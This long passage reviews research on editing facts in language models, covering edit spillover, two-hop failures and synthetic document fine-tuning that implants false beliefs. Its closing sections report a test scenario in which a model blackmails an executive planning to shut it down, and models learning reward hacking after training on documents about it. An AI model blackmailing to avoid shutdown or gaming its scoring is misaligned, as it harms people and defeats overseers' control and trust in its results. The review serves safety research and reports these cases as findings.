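After AlphaEdit changes Japan's head of state, the model can use the new fact when the prompt names Japan, but almost never when it has to infer the country. This is evidence against a single record for each entity, since a change to a single record of Japan should appear in both cases. The edit probably fails in the second case because the model infers the country only after the early layers that AlphaEdit changed.

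Evidence from unedited models makes one possible defense of the single record less plausible, namely that AlphaEdit left the record unchanged and only added a stronger signal at the word "Japan". In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on artificial facts divided into two groups. The training data included every fact on its own, but two-hop questions only about facts in the first group.

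The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact was from the first group, whichever group the first fact came from. They failed if the second fact was from the other group, although they had learned both facts. Zhang and colleagues explain this by how the layers divide the work. When a question needs one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. The upper layers therefore never learn the fact, but they need it when it is the second fact in a two-hop question. These models had to store a fact in both the lower and upper layers to use it in both ways.

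The same experiment offers some support for a shared filler code. The researchers took the bridge's vector from one fact and used it in a question that reached the same entity through another fact. The model began to answer correctly with the substituted vector partway through training, at about the time it began to answer new two-hop questions. A transformer can therefore learn a common representation of the bridge and still lack the second fact in the layers that would use it.

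### Putting the fact where the second lookup happens

If upper layers need their own copy of a fact, an editor could provide one. He et al. tried this in GPT-J with "redundant editing", which uses ROME to write each edit into several layers.

| Accuracy in GPT-J | Layer 5 only | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop, edited fact first | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Two-hop, edited fact last | 3.9% | 39.8% |
| Average of all two-hop questions | 16.1% | 31.6% |
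| Similar subjects keep their old answer | 76.3% | 17.0% |

The average nearly doubled, but only because of questions where the edited fact comes last. Extra copies should help on these questions if the second lookup happens in higher layers. But the answer to these questions is also the new word, which the edited model now favored for most similar subjects too. Much of the gain could therefore come from the model producing the new word too readily. He and colleagues list this kind of overfitting among ROME's failures. The edited model's text also became very repetitive.

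*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) chooses the layers to edit more carefully. In its account, the unnamed bridge activates "query neurons", which activate "value neurons" in later layers that build up the answer. ACE identifies the layers where each kind of neuron matters for a type of knowledge and edits both sets. It improved multi-hop accuracy over PMET, an earlier relative of MEMIT, by 9.44% on GPT-J and 37.46% on Qwen3-8B. Skipping the value layers lowered accuracy by 40.45%, and skipping the query layers lowered it by 16.51%. This supports the idea that the usual edits miss layers that the second lookup needs, though an overall score doesn't show how much each kind of question improved.

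Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the need for a second copy by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The model then passes its result through the same layers again, so a fact it learns on the first pass is available on the second. These looped models answered all types of two-hop question in the artificial task, including those that ordinary transformers always failed. Looping can't repair an existing model, but its success here is good evidence that the missing copy caused the failures.

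### Whether the model needs practice at reasoning

Other researchers think edited models haven't learned to reason with the new fact, so they train the models to do this. CaKE, a method by Yao and colleagues (2025), has another language model write practice questions for every edit. Gao and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own multi-hop questions, then train it on the answers it gives when the new fact is in its prompt.

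In Shi's tests, practice of this kind made little difference to bridge questions. CaKE scored 0.27, 0.34 and 0.31 on the three models, compared with 0.30 for plain fine-tuning, and training on self-written questions scored 0.34, 0.38 and 0.38. CaKE did better on questions whose answers were already in its training text. BRACE, a method that describes the bridge in the same words in both facts, scored about 0.36. Shi was promoting a rival method and gave the self-trained models only about five questions per edit, so these scores may understate how well the other methods can work.

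But Balesni and colleagues had found something similar before any of these methods existed. They trained models on two-hop questions with answers for 450 chains, but the models did no better than chance on the other 243. Models can combine the same kinds of facts when both are in the prompt, which suggests that they can do the reasoning.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that practice may help for a different reason, by putting facts where the second lookup can access them. In their models, a fact became usable as a second step once it had appeared in two-hop questions. They also got much of this benefit without such questions by training the upper layers on single facts, with the subject and relation supplied as internal vectors instead of words. If this explanation is right, practice would have to cover the facts needed for the second step.

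### Reasoning in writing

A model that can reason before it answers has an easier task. Once it has written "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan", it can read "Japan" in its own text and start the second lookup from that name in the early layers. This avoids both the unreadable bridge and the missing copy in the upper layers. It would also help with AlphaEdit's weak case, because the model would write the edited subject's name before looking up the new fact about it.

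Zhong and colleagues found that prompting GPT-J to reason step by step made almost no difference to its accuracy before editing, but raised it from 7.4% to 19.9% after ROME edits. Balesni and colleagues saw a far larger difference in newer models, whose accuracy on a set of invented facts rose from chance to good when they reasoned step by step.

Some methods rely on written reasoning instead of editing the stored fact. *RippleCOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts the new fact in the prompt with five worked examples of multi-step reasoning. With this prompt, GPT-J answered 81.7% of MQuAKE's questions correctly, compared with 18.1% after ROME edits. On RippleEdits it scored 47.5%, about the same as after ROME edits. The worked examples came from MQuAKE, which may explain why the method did so much better there.

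Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model once to reason over new facts, then use a search tool to supply the relevant ones for each question (*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*). Models using this method reached 92% accuracy on facts stated in ordinary prose. But these systems work only if the new fact is in the prompt, and the weights still contain the old one.

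Written reasoning also helps only if the model writes down the right intermediate step. A direct question about the head of state of Lena Hart's country makes it obvious that the model should first identify her country of citizenship. In an article about her career, the model might mention "her president" without first stating that country, and could still name the president of her pre-edit country.

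## Why edits change facts they should leave alone

An edit can fail to update facts that follow from it and also change unrelated facts. If engineers edit a model to say that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan, the model may then name the wrong head of state for her country and also give an unrelated person the wrong birthplace. The second error is called spillover. When an edit changes a single weight matrix, a short calculation shows how much it changes that matrix's output for other inputs.

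### How much of an edit leaks

A ROME edit makes the edited subject's key k* produce v* instead of Wk*, and it also changes the output for keys that overlap with k*. Multiplying the ROME update by another key k gives

W′k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor is the whole change the editor wanted for Lena Hart, and the fraction is the share of that change that reaches the other key. The fraction is 1 if the two keys are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular after C⁻¹ has reduced the weight of common patterns of neuron activity.

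If C is the identity matrix, k* = (1, 0) and k = (0.6, 0.8), the numerator is 0.6 and the denominator is 1, so 60% of the edit leaks. Both keys have length one, so this share is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 53 degrees. Two keys can therefore point in quite different directions and still share more than half of an edit.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the formula to a series of edits, where the leaks add up and all the later edits degrade the earliest ones. The paper also measured the share for pairs drawn from 128 facts in 11 models. Most values were close to zero, especially in larger models, but every layer of every model had some overlap.

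A few pairs overlapped completely. In GPT-J's first layer, the share was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. The endings of the names explain such overlaps better than related content, the cause Hu and colleagues give. Their keys come from the last token of each name, and GPT-J's first MLP layer runs in parallel with attention, so that token has not yet received information from the others. Names that end in the same token therefore have the same key. Editors normally write to later layers, where the key can reflect the whole name.

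### The same leak in fine-tuning

Wang and Sun derive a similar result for gradient descent. Suppose two entities produce the neuron activations α and β in an MLP layer, and the layer's output matrix turns these into the representations a and b. With loss L and step size η, one training step changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the update that reduces the error on a. The second is the update meant for b, multiplied by the overlap αᵀβ. If the training text is only about b, the first term is zero but a still moves. With β = (1, 0) and α = (0.6, 0.8), a moves 60% as far as b, as in the ROME example. Unlike plain gradient descent, ROME uses C⁻¹ to discount directions that many keys share.

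This derivation covers one layer and treats the activations as fixed. In training, the lower layers change too, and Wang and Sun argue that the distortions accumulate with depth. The memory layer that helped their models reverse facts works by removing this overlap. Widening the ordinary layers to about the same number of parameters helped only slightly, so the problem seems to have been overlap rather than a lack of capacity.

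*EngramEdit* (2026) reports similar evidence from 5,000 edits to a model that looks up learned vectors by short sequences of tokens. About 91% of the edited facts used vectors that no other edit used. The other 9%, which shared vectors with other edits, accounted for 48 of the 49 failed edits. But accuracy on facts that should stay the same was similar in both groups, so this is evidence that edits interfere with each other more than with unedited facts.

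Neither formula takes into account what the facts mean, and codes can overlap because of related content, similar names, similar wording or chance. For example, fine-tuning can write part of a new fact at the words "citizen of", where the keys are probably similar whoever the question is about. This may be why fine-tuning damaged facts about other people's citizenships more than unrelated facts in Shi's tests. The formulas also don't limit leakage to facts, so a factual edit could shift a model's answers to ethical questions.

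### Predicting which facts will move

If overlap causes spillover, measuring it beforehand should show which facts are at risk. An early measure was GradSim, which Qin, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*. For each fact, they calculated the gradient of the probability of its answer, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. GradSim is the cosine similarity of two facts' gradients:

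GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

where q is a question and a its answer. For a very small step along one fact's gradient, the other fact's probability must rise if the similarity is positive and fall if it is negative. Real edits are much larger, so whether GradSim predicts their effects is an empirical question. With ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, its correlation with how well an edit reached its consequences was as high as 0.85.

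Some of the patterns make no logical sense. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the original and negated statements were very similar, so the edit made the same answer more likely for both. In Baichuan, a Chinese-English model, by contrast, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a similarity near zero, and an edit in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other.

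GradSim did much worse at predicting spillover. On the two RippleEdits tests of facts that should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the right answer's log-probability. One possible reason is that spillover can raise or lower this log-probability, and they measured rises and falls together. GradSim might therefore predict the size of a change but not its direction.

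Baser and colleagues measured only the size. Their score for a pair of facts, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity of two residual stream vectors, one for each fact, taken at the last token of the fact's subject. Both vectors come from the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important for recalling facts, usually about a third of the way through the model. CLaRE needs no gradients, so it is practical for large collections, and they calculated it for every pair among 11,427 facts.

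To test it, they took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, edited one fact in each pair, and measured the effect on the unedited fact, using five editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT). One measure was the distance between the model's scores for all possible next tokens before and after the edit. The other was the absolute change in the log-probability of the unedited fact's answer. The table gives the range of rank correlations over both measures and all five methods.

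| Model | CLaRE | GradSim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.31 to 0.47 |

Edits had little effect on facts whose similarity to the edited fact was below about 0.7, and the effect rose steeply above that. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above this threshold with 1,257 other facts. One cluster of closely linked facts covered 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects.

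The correlations would probably be lower for random pairs. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes in a trial edit. Most pairs in the collection have a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, where edits change little, so a random sample would contain few large effects to predict. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the paper's layer-by-layer analysis gives correlations of 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama-3-8B on the first measure, while its main results give 0.80 to 0.88.

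A change in probability doesn't always change the answer. When an edit made English the official language of Germany, the log-probability that Llama-3-8B gave to Polish as the official language of Poland changed by 1.43. Assuming natural logarithms, that is about a fourfold change in probability, but the model could still have answered "Polish". Baser and colleagues list these two facts among the pairs that barely changed despite high similarity, and they describe CLaRE as an indicator of risk. They tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

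### Other facts about the same entity

The leakage formula gives a fraction of 1 for facts about Lena Hart when her name comes first, because those facts share a key. For facts about a stranger, the fraction is usually much smaller and depends on how the two keys overlap.

Facts about the edited entity should therefore be at greater risk. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* by making 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. For each edit, they checked one unrelated fact about the same subject and one about a different subject. Fine-tuning, ROME, AlphaEdit and an older method called MEND all damaged the facts about the same subject more.

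This kind of spillover results from a shared entity record. The editor has to design a better value to prevent it, because a more careful choice of key can't. DiKE, a method from the same researchers, trains a small network to split the subject's vector into two parts. The first part should still let the model answer the question that the edit is about, and the second should let it answer other questions about the subject. DiKE changes only the first part, recombines the two, and writes the result with a rank-one update. It preserved other facts about the subject considerably better than earlier methods, with similar success on the edit itself.

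CLaRE gives all facts about Lena Hart the same similarity to the edited fact if her name comes first, so it can't show whether her birthplace or her employer is more likely to change.

### Facts about other entities

Spillover to other entities is harder to check for, because the damaged facts may have no obvious connection to the edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* measured it on about 30,000 linked facts using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. After 200 ROME edits to closely connected facts, perplexity rose by 227 for facts one link away from an edit and by 229 for facts with no path to any edit. When the edits were scattered, distance from the edit mattered more, and perplexity rose by 386 for facts one link away and by 244 for unconnected facts. With MEMIT, none of these changes was larger than about 4, so the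 damage depends heavily on the editing method.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters on false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then repeated questions that the models had previously answered correctly, about facts up to five links away from the false ones. In one set of runs on Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of these answers became wrong at one link and 75% at five. Because the damage falls so slowly with distance, fine-tuning probably disrupted the model's recall broadly, and did not just spread errors between particular facts.

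Similar names explained little of this damage. When two entities had nearly identical names, 64% of the answers became wrong, compared with 35% when the names were very different. But fewer than 1% of the pairs had such similar names, and the overall correlation between similarity and damage was 0.05. The popularity of the answer mattered more. In all four models, facts were more likely to break when many other facts pointed to the same answer. The researchers suggest that such facts share pathways with many other facts.

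This suggests protecting popular facts during an edit. The researchers did this by adding a penalty for changing the model's output on a small set of prompts about such facts. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average share of broken answers fell from 80% to 68%, compared with 75% when the protected facts were chosen at random. The choice mattered more in one test on a 31-billion-parameter model, where protecting popular facts reduced the share from 9% to 6% but protecting random ones raised it to 35%.

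### Whether the trade-off is forced

An edit to Lena Hart's citizenship should change which country issues her passport and leave her neighbour's passport alone. Both outcomes depend on how far the edit spreads, so an editor might have to choose between updating the facts that follow from the edit (propagation) and preserving other facts (locality). Some results seem to show this tradeoff. When He et al. wrote facts into six layers of GPT-J instead of one, the model's accuracy on two-hop questions nearly doubled, but it lost its old answers for most similar subjects.

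*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that the trade-off is unavoidable. A model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions. Each edit would therefore disturb every other feature by about 1.6% of the edit's size. If these disturbances are random, they grow with the square root of the number of edits, and after about 4,000 edits they are as large as a single edit.

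However, an edit to one key doesn't have to leak to another that overlaps with it. AlphaEdit's projection can keep an edit away from protected keys that overlap with Lena Hart's, but this causes larger changes for unprotected keys. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so an editor can protect many keys, including those of neighbouring facts, before those changes become severe. It can't protect every possible key, though, and it can't separate two facts that share the same one.

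Huang and colleagues compared five editing methods on GPT-J. They counted how many of the facts that should change did change, and how many of the facts that should stay the same changed anyway.

| Method | Facts that should change and did | Facts that should stay the same but broke |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 58% | 66% |
| PMET | 59% | 66% |
| ROME | 60% | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | 67% | 71% |
| GLAME | 68% | 54% |

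The first four methods fit a trade-off, since the one that propagates best also does the most damage. But GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to find related facts, does best on both measures. Damage also rose steadily with the similarity between the edit's key and the keys of facts to preserve. Propagation was highest at moderate similarity and could fall when similar keys needed different new answers.

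Their own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, plans a whole group of changes before writing any of them. For each edit, it lists related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. It then chooses new values v_i for the facts that should change by minimising

Σ_i −log P(o_i | v_i) + α Σ_i (1 + d_i)‖v_i − Wk_i‖² + β Σ_{i<j} s_ij‖v_i − v_j‖²

The first term favours values that produce the new answers o_i. The second penalises large changes, especially at keys close to one the editor wants to preserve, since d_i is the key's highest similarity to any preserved key. The third keeps two values close together when their keys are close, because s_ij is larger for closer keys. The method rejects an edit if the chosen values don't reliably produce the new answers, and otherwise writes the values as AlphaEdit does.

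| Score on RippleEdits, Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | Joint optimisation, no refusals | Joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | 99.2 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| Logical generalization | 60.5 | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| Subject aliasing | 62.6 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Relation specificity (should stay the same) | 55.7 | 66.5 | 72.4 |

Propagation and locality both improved, even when the method carried out every edit. Refusing 3.7% of the edits raised the scores for related facts by about six more points, possibly because the researchers made the edits in sequence and a bad edit can damage earlier ones. Refusing them also lowered success on the edits themselves by about three points.

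Removing the terms one at a time shows that they have mostly separate effects. Without the second term, relation specificity fell by 16 points and logical generalization by only 1. Without the third, logical generalization fell by 11 points and relation specificity by 4. If propagation and locality always traded off against each other, removing a term that helps one should have improved the other, but both scores fell each time.

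Other methods have also reduced spillover while keeping the intended edit. Shi's LEGIBLE improved two-hop accuracy and preserved other facts better than fine-tuning did. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) studied models that apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. The probability a model assigned to the key words before training predicted how strongly this would happen. Rewriting the training text with intermediate steps, or pruning the weight updates, reduced the effect by 50% to 95% while the models still learned the new text.

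Joint optimisation, though, uses logical rules to generate the related facts and writes their new answers along with the edit. The comparison is fair because the other methods received the same lists of facts, but a high score doesn't mean that the model has worked out the consequences itself. If the list omits the embassy that Lena Hart should contact when she loses her passport abroad, the method has no new answer to write, and the model has to derive it from her citizenship.

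## Editing beliefs with training documents

A person who believes that Lena Hart has become Japanese can think of the Japanese embassy without being given a list of the belief's consequences. Some researchers therefore try to give a model the belief itself by training it on thousands of invented documents that presuppose the claim.

### What would count as a belief

Slocum and colleagues look for three signs that a model has learned more than the answer to one question:

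- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when it reasons for longer or when someone argues against it.
- Internal representation: the model's activations for the fact resemble its activations for other things it treats as true.

Belief in this sense is measured against a fact learned in pretraining, so it comes in degrees. This definition leaves open whether models have beliefs in the way people do. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, likewise say that a model "believes" a fact when it behaves as if the fact were true.

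It may also be unclear whose belief an edit changes. Language models learn from text by many authors, and on one view they simulate these authors and have no opinions of their own. An edit might then change what one simulated author says and leave the others unchanged. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, suggest this as one possible reason edits fail to carry over to other contexts. Training for truthful answers probably pushes a model towards a single view, but they note that nobody knows how far.

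### One new fact, many possible worlds

Suppose a model learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. This doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both citizens of some third country, so a benchmark can't specify what the model should now say about Obama's nationality. Hase and colleagues argue that this problem is common, because any edit that only denies something true leaves many possibilities open. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1979 considering the world most similar to the actual one, but it's often unclear which world that is.

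Most of what follows from a fact is only probable, and how probable depends on the model's other beliefs. In Lena Hart's case, the head-of-state question has one right answer, but whether she now lives in Japan depends on why she changed citizenship, and a one-sentence edit doesn't give the reason.

One reply is to build a world in which the right answers are known. Hase and colleagues generated a corpus of 204 million tokens in which some facts make others likely. For example, where a person studied affects their probable occupation. An ideal Bayesian reasoner can then calculate how an edit to the school should change the occupation:

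p(occupation | person) = Σ_school p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

The same calculation applies to Lena Hart. Suppose that 90% of the Japanese citizens in a model's training data live in Japan, and 1% of everyone else does. If an edit makes the model 95% sure that she is a Japanese citizen, its probability that she lives in Japan should be 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 86%.

The researchers trained a small transformer on the corpus and edited it with rank-one LoRA. The edited model always gave the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a linked question, the model answered it correctly 1% of the time.

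That figure is harsher than a realistic test would give. In the artificial world, a person's occupation is drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on the school, so the reasoner disregards earlier sentences about that person's occupation once the school changes. In our world, someone who has often read that Lena Hart is a violinist shouldn't stop believing it on learning that she studied somewhere unexpected. Other checks avoid this problem. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to one whatever the facts are, and the model's probabilities broke this rule both before and after editing.

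Slocum and colleagues reply, more practically, that the editor can describe the new world in detail so that the model has less to infer.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning starts with such a description and has four steps:

1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world where the claim is true. For Lena Hart, it could explain when and why she became Japanese, whether she kept her old citizenship and where she lives now.
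2. Plan the documents. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles or textbook chapters, and then specific ideas for each type. The pipeline in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, which makes 33,000 ideas.
3. Write and revise. The language model writes each document, then criticises and rewrites it. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision strengthened the resulting belief and a second round did not.
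4. Train. They add a short tag to the start of each document, mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and fine-tune the model with LoRA to predict the next token.

The model isn't trained to predict the tag itself, so it learns to produce these documents when it sees the tag. This makes it less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. The documents average about 500 tokens, and a full set costs about $80 to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model. The model usually started to show signs of belief after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

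Varied documents may work well because they store the claim in more of the places that later computation draws on. Repeating one sentence changes the weights for the same few contexts each time. In a varied corpus, Lena Hart's citizenship also helps predict what follows "her passport" or "the prime minister of her new country". Predicting the name after the second phrase takes two hops, from Hart to her country and from that country to its prime minister, so training could store the claim in the later layers used for the second hop as well as in the early layers that process her name.

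This is a hypothesis. Slocum and colleagues found that variety makes a belief more general, but this doesn't show where the models stored the claim. The models may have learned many consequences one by one. A side experiment offers weak evidence against that. Rank-one LoRA updates also implanted beliefs well, although they needed ten passes through the documents instead of one. A rank-one update adds only one output direction to each matrix, which leaves little room for many unrelated associations. The evidence is weak because LoRA usually changes many matrices at once.

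### How deep the implanted beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods: prompting, mechanistic editing and synthetic document fine-tuning. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best. For mechanistic editing, they split the universe context into single-sentence facts and wrote these into the model with AlphaEdit.

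One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how broadly the models applied it, the researchers asked them for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Prompted and fine-tuned models mostly used the false claim, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

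The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because AlphaEdit links a short subject to a short object, while a clause from a detailed narrative has long phrases in both places. The vector at the end of a long phrase reflects everything before it. Generating more rewrites of each fact didn't help. The result is therefore better evidence about editing whole narratives than about editing one person's citizenship.

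False claims implanted by fine-tuning were more robust than those introduced by prompting. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas fine-tuned models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. Longer reasoning made little difference to fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B, which changed position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In tests on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, implanted claims were at least as robust in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

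For the third criterion, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or fine-tuning, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the true one as false. Prompted models passed this test but then abandoned the false claim under pressure, so passing it is not enough to show a firm belief.

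In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to tell the true facts from the false ones, each time leaving out one fact and testing the probe on it. The probes identified most of the false facts as false, but not the most plausible ones.

| Type of claim | Example | Result of fine-tuning on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Strict probes missed all of these |
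| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Strict probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up in conversation, but strict probes caught it |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny, and strict probes caught it |

The probability that the model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question before training predicted much of the later success, with r² near 0.6 on most measures. By this standard, a new citizenship for Lena Hart should be easy to implant, since people can change citizenship.

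A probe that can detect an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected traces of that. But the blatant errors also produced inconsistent behaviour. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but said it was wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

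These tests also don't show that fine-tuning on documents solves the two-hop problem, because the models could write "450°F" first and then reason from their own text.

### What the documents need

Slocum and colleagues started from poor documents, with contradictions, vague statements and placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude fix one kind of flaw at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context helped substantially, as did stating the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

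Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none also made no difference. A notice at the top saying that the document was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief weakened belief only in the blatantly false claims. The models could recognise what such a notice meant when asked, but they learned the claim anyway.

One change that did prevent the belief was training on conversations in which the system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Experiments like this let researchers test whose belief an edit changes.

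### Facts supplied in a tag

Each new claim needs its own corpus and training run. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model to believe any claim placed inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. They generated documents about many false facts and put the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then tested the model on facts it had not trained on.

An answer counted as a belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the rate of such answers was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Increasing the number of documents per fact helped less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, the rate was 0.28 with 100 documents per fact and 0.32 with 500.

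This resembles the effect of variety on binding within a prompt. Training on thousands of different facts in the tag may lead a model to learn a role, roughly "what is true here", that any fact can fill. That role would be a shared slot in the sense of a shared role code. But nobody has looked for such a code in these models, and part of the improvement could come from the total amount of training, which grew with the number of facts.

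The beliefs were weaker than those from separate training runs, especially when the user challenged them. In one test, after the user disputed the false claim twice, the trained model still held it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model with the claim in its prompt. Models trained on a single claim held it even more often. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim and not mentioning the tag raised the 47% to 55%. But it also trained the model on the behaviour that the researchers use to measure belief, so the model may have learned not to mention the tag.

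Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, are another reason for caution. After training, it acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time it did so without mentioning the prompt. It seems to have treated the tag mainly as an instruction.

Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations into words. At each position, they counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the ten strongest. At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.01 for both. We would expect this if the model had stopped registering the facts as false. But training also reduced the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model may have become less critical of its system prompt in general rather than come to believe each fact.

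### Uses in safety research

Sutradhar and Roger describe several uses for implanted beliefs. Models may behave well in tests because they notice they are being tested, so researchers could make a model believe that a test scenario is real, or give it false information about an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it acts on it. They could replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. They could also build models with known flaws to check whether auditors find those flaws. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) adds that researchers have used training documents to teach models about their own training.

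The facts tag did not help in a first attempt at this. In the scenario, an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs when the tag included the fact that the situation was real, and in 13 of 120 without that fact. The training had a much larger effect. The original model used blackmail in 121 of 240 runs, and the model trained to use the tag did so in 33. An auditor who used the trained model to learn about the original would have seriously underestimated how often the original uses blackmail.

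### What else the training changes

The implanted claim itself can also spill over into other contexts. When trained without the tag and the web pages, Slocum and colleagues' models mentioned the claim in answers to distantly related questions. The average change in a model's activations carried clear traces of the claim even on ordinary web text. The tag and the web pages both reduced this spillover but didn't eliminate it.

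The training can also make a model worse at telling invented things from real ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact, whether various things were real. For invented minerals, rivers and companies, the average probability of "real" rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while for real things it stayed near 0.95. The invented things were unrelated to the implanted facts, so the models seem to have learned to accept unfamiliar names more readily. The effect was smaller in the model trained with the tag, which gave invented things an average probability of 0.116.

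Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report the opposite problem at Apollo Research. Their models often recalled an implanted fact when asked but did not use it in tasks where it should have mattered. For instance, a document about European regulators preferring defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites TypeScript code, while documents about regulators and TypeScript would. Dropping the tag and the web pages also helped.

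This limits what the generality tests can establish. If the documents have to resemble the task, the model may be learning an association with that kind of task rather than a fact it can use anywhere. The precautions that keep a model from mentioning a claim too often may also keep it from using the claim when it should. Højmark and Scheurer also saw side effects on general ability, including lower benchmark scores. One model, gpt-oss-120b, trailed off into gibberish in 2% to 10% of its answers.

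Training on documents can change what a model does as well as what it says. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to exploit flaws in how its work is scored (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The documents contained no demonstrations of this behavior, but training on them could increase or decrease how often a model did it.

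### When an old association survives

A model can pass behavioural tests of a belief and still learn from later training as if it lacked the belief. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this with reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Models that learn to reward hack can become harmful in unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment. Telling the model in its training prompts that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this misalignment.

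Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws. The model then described reward hacking more favourably in direct questions, indirect tasks and debates. Next, they trained it on programming problems where it could cheat, and it learned to. The documents had made its behaviour more harmful. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful behaviour, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without training on the documents.

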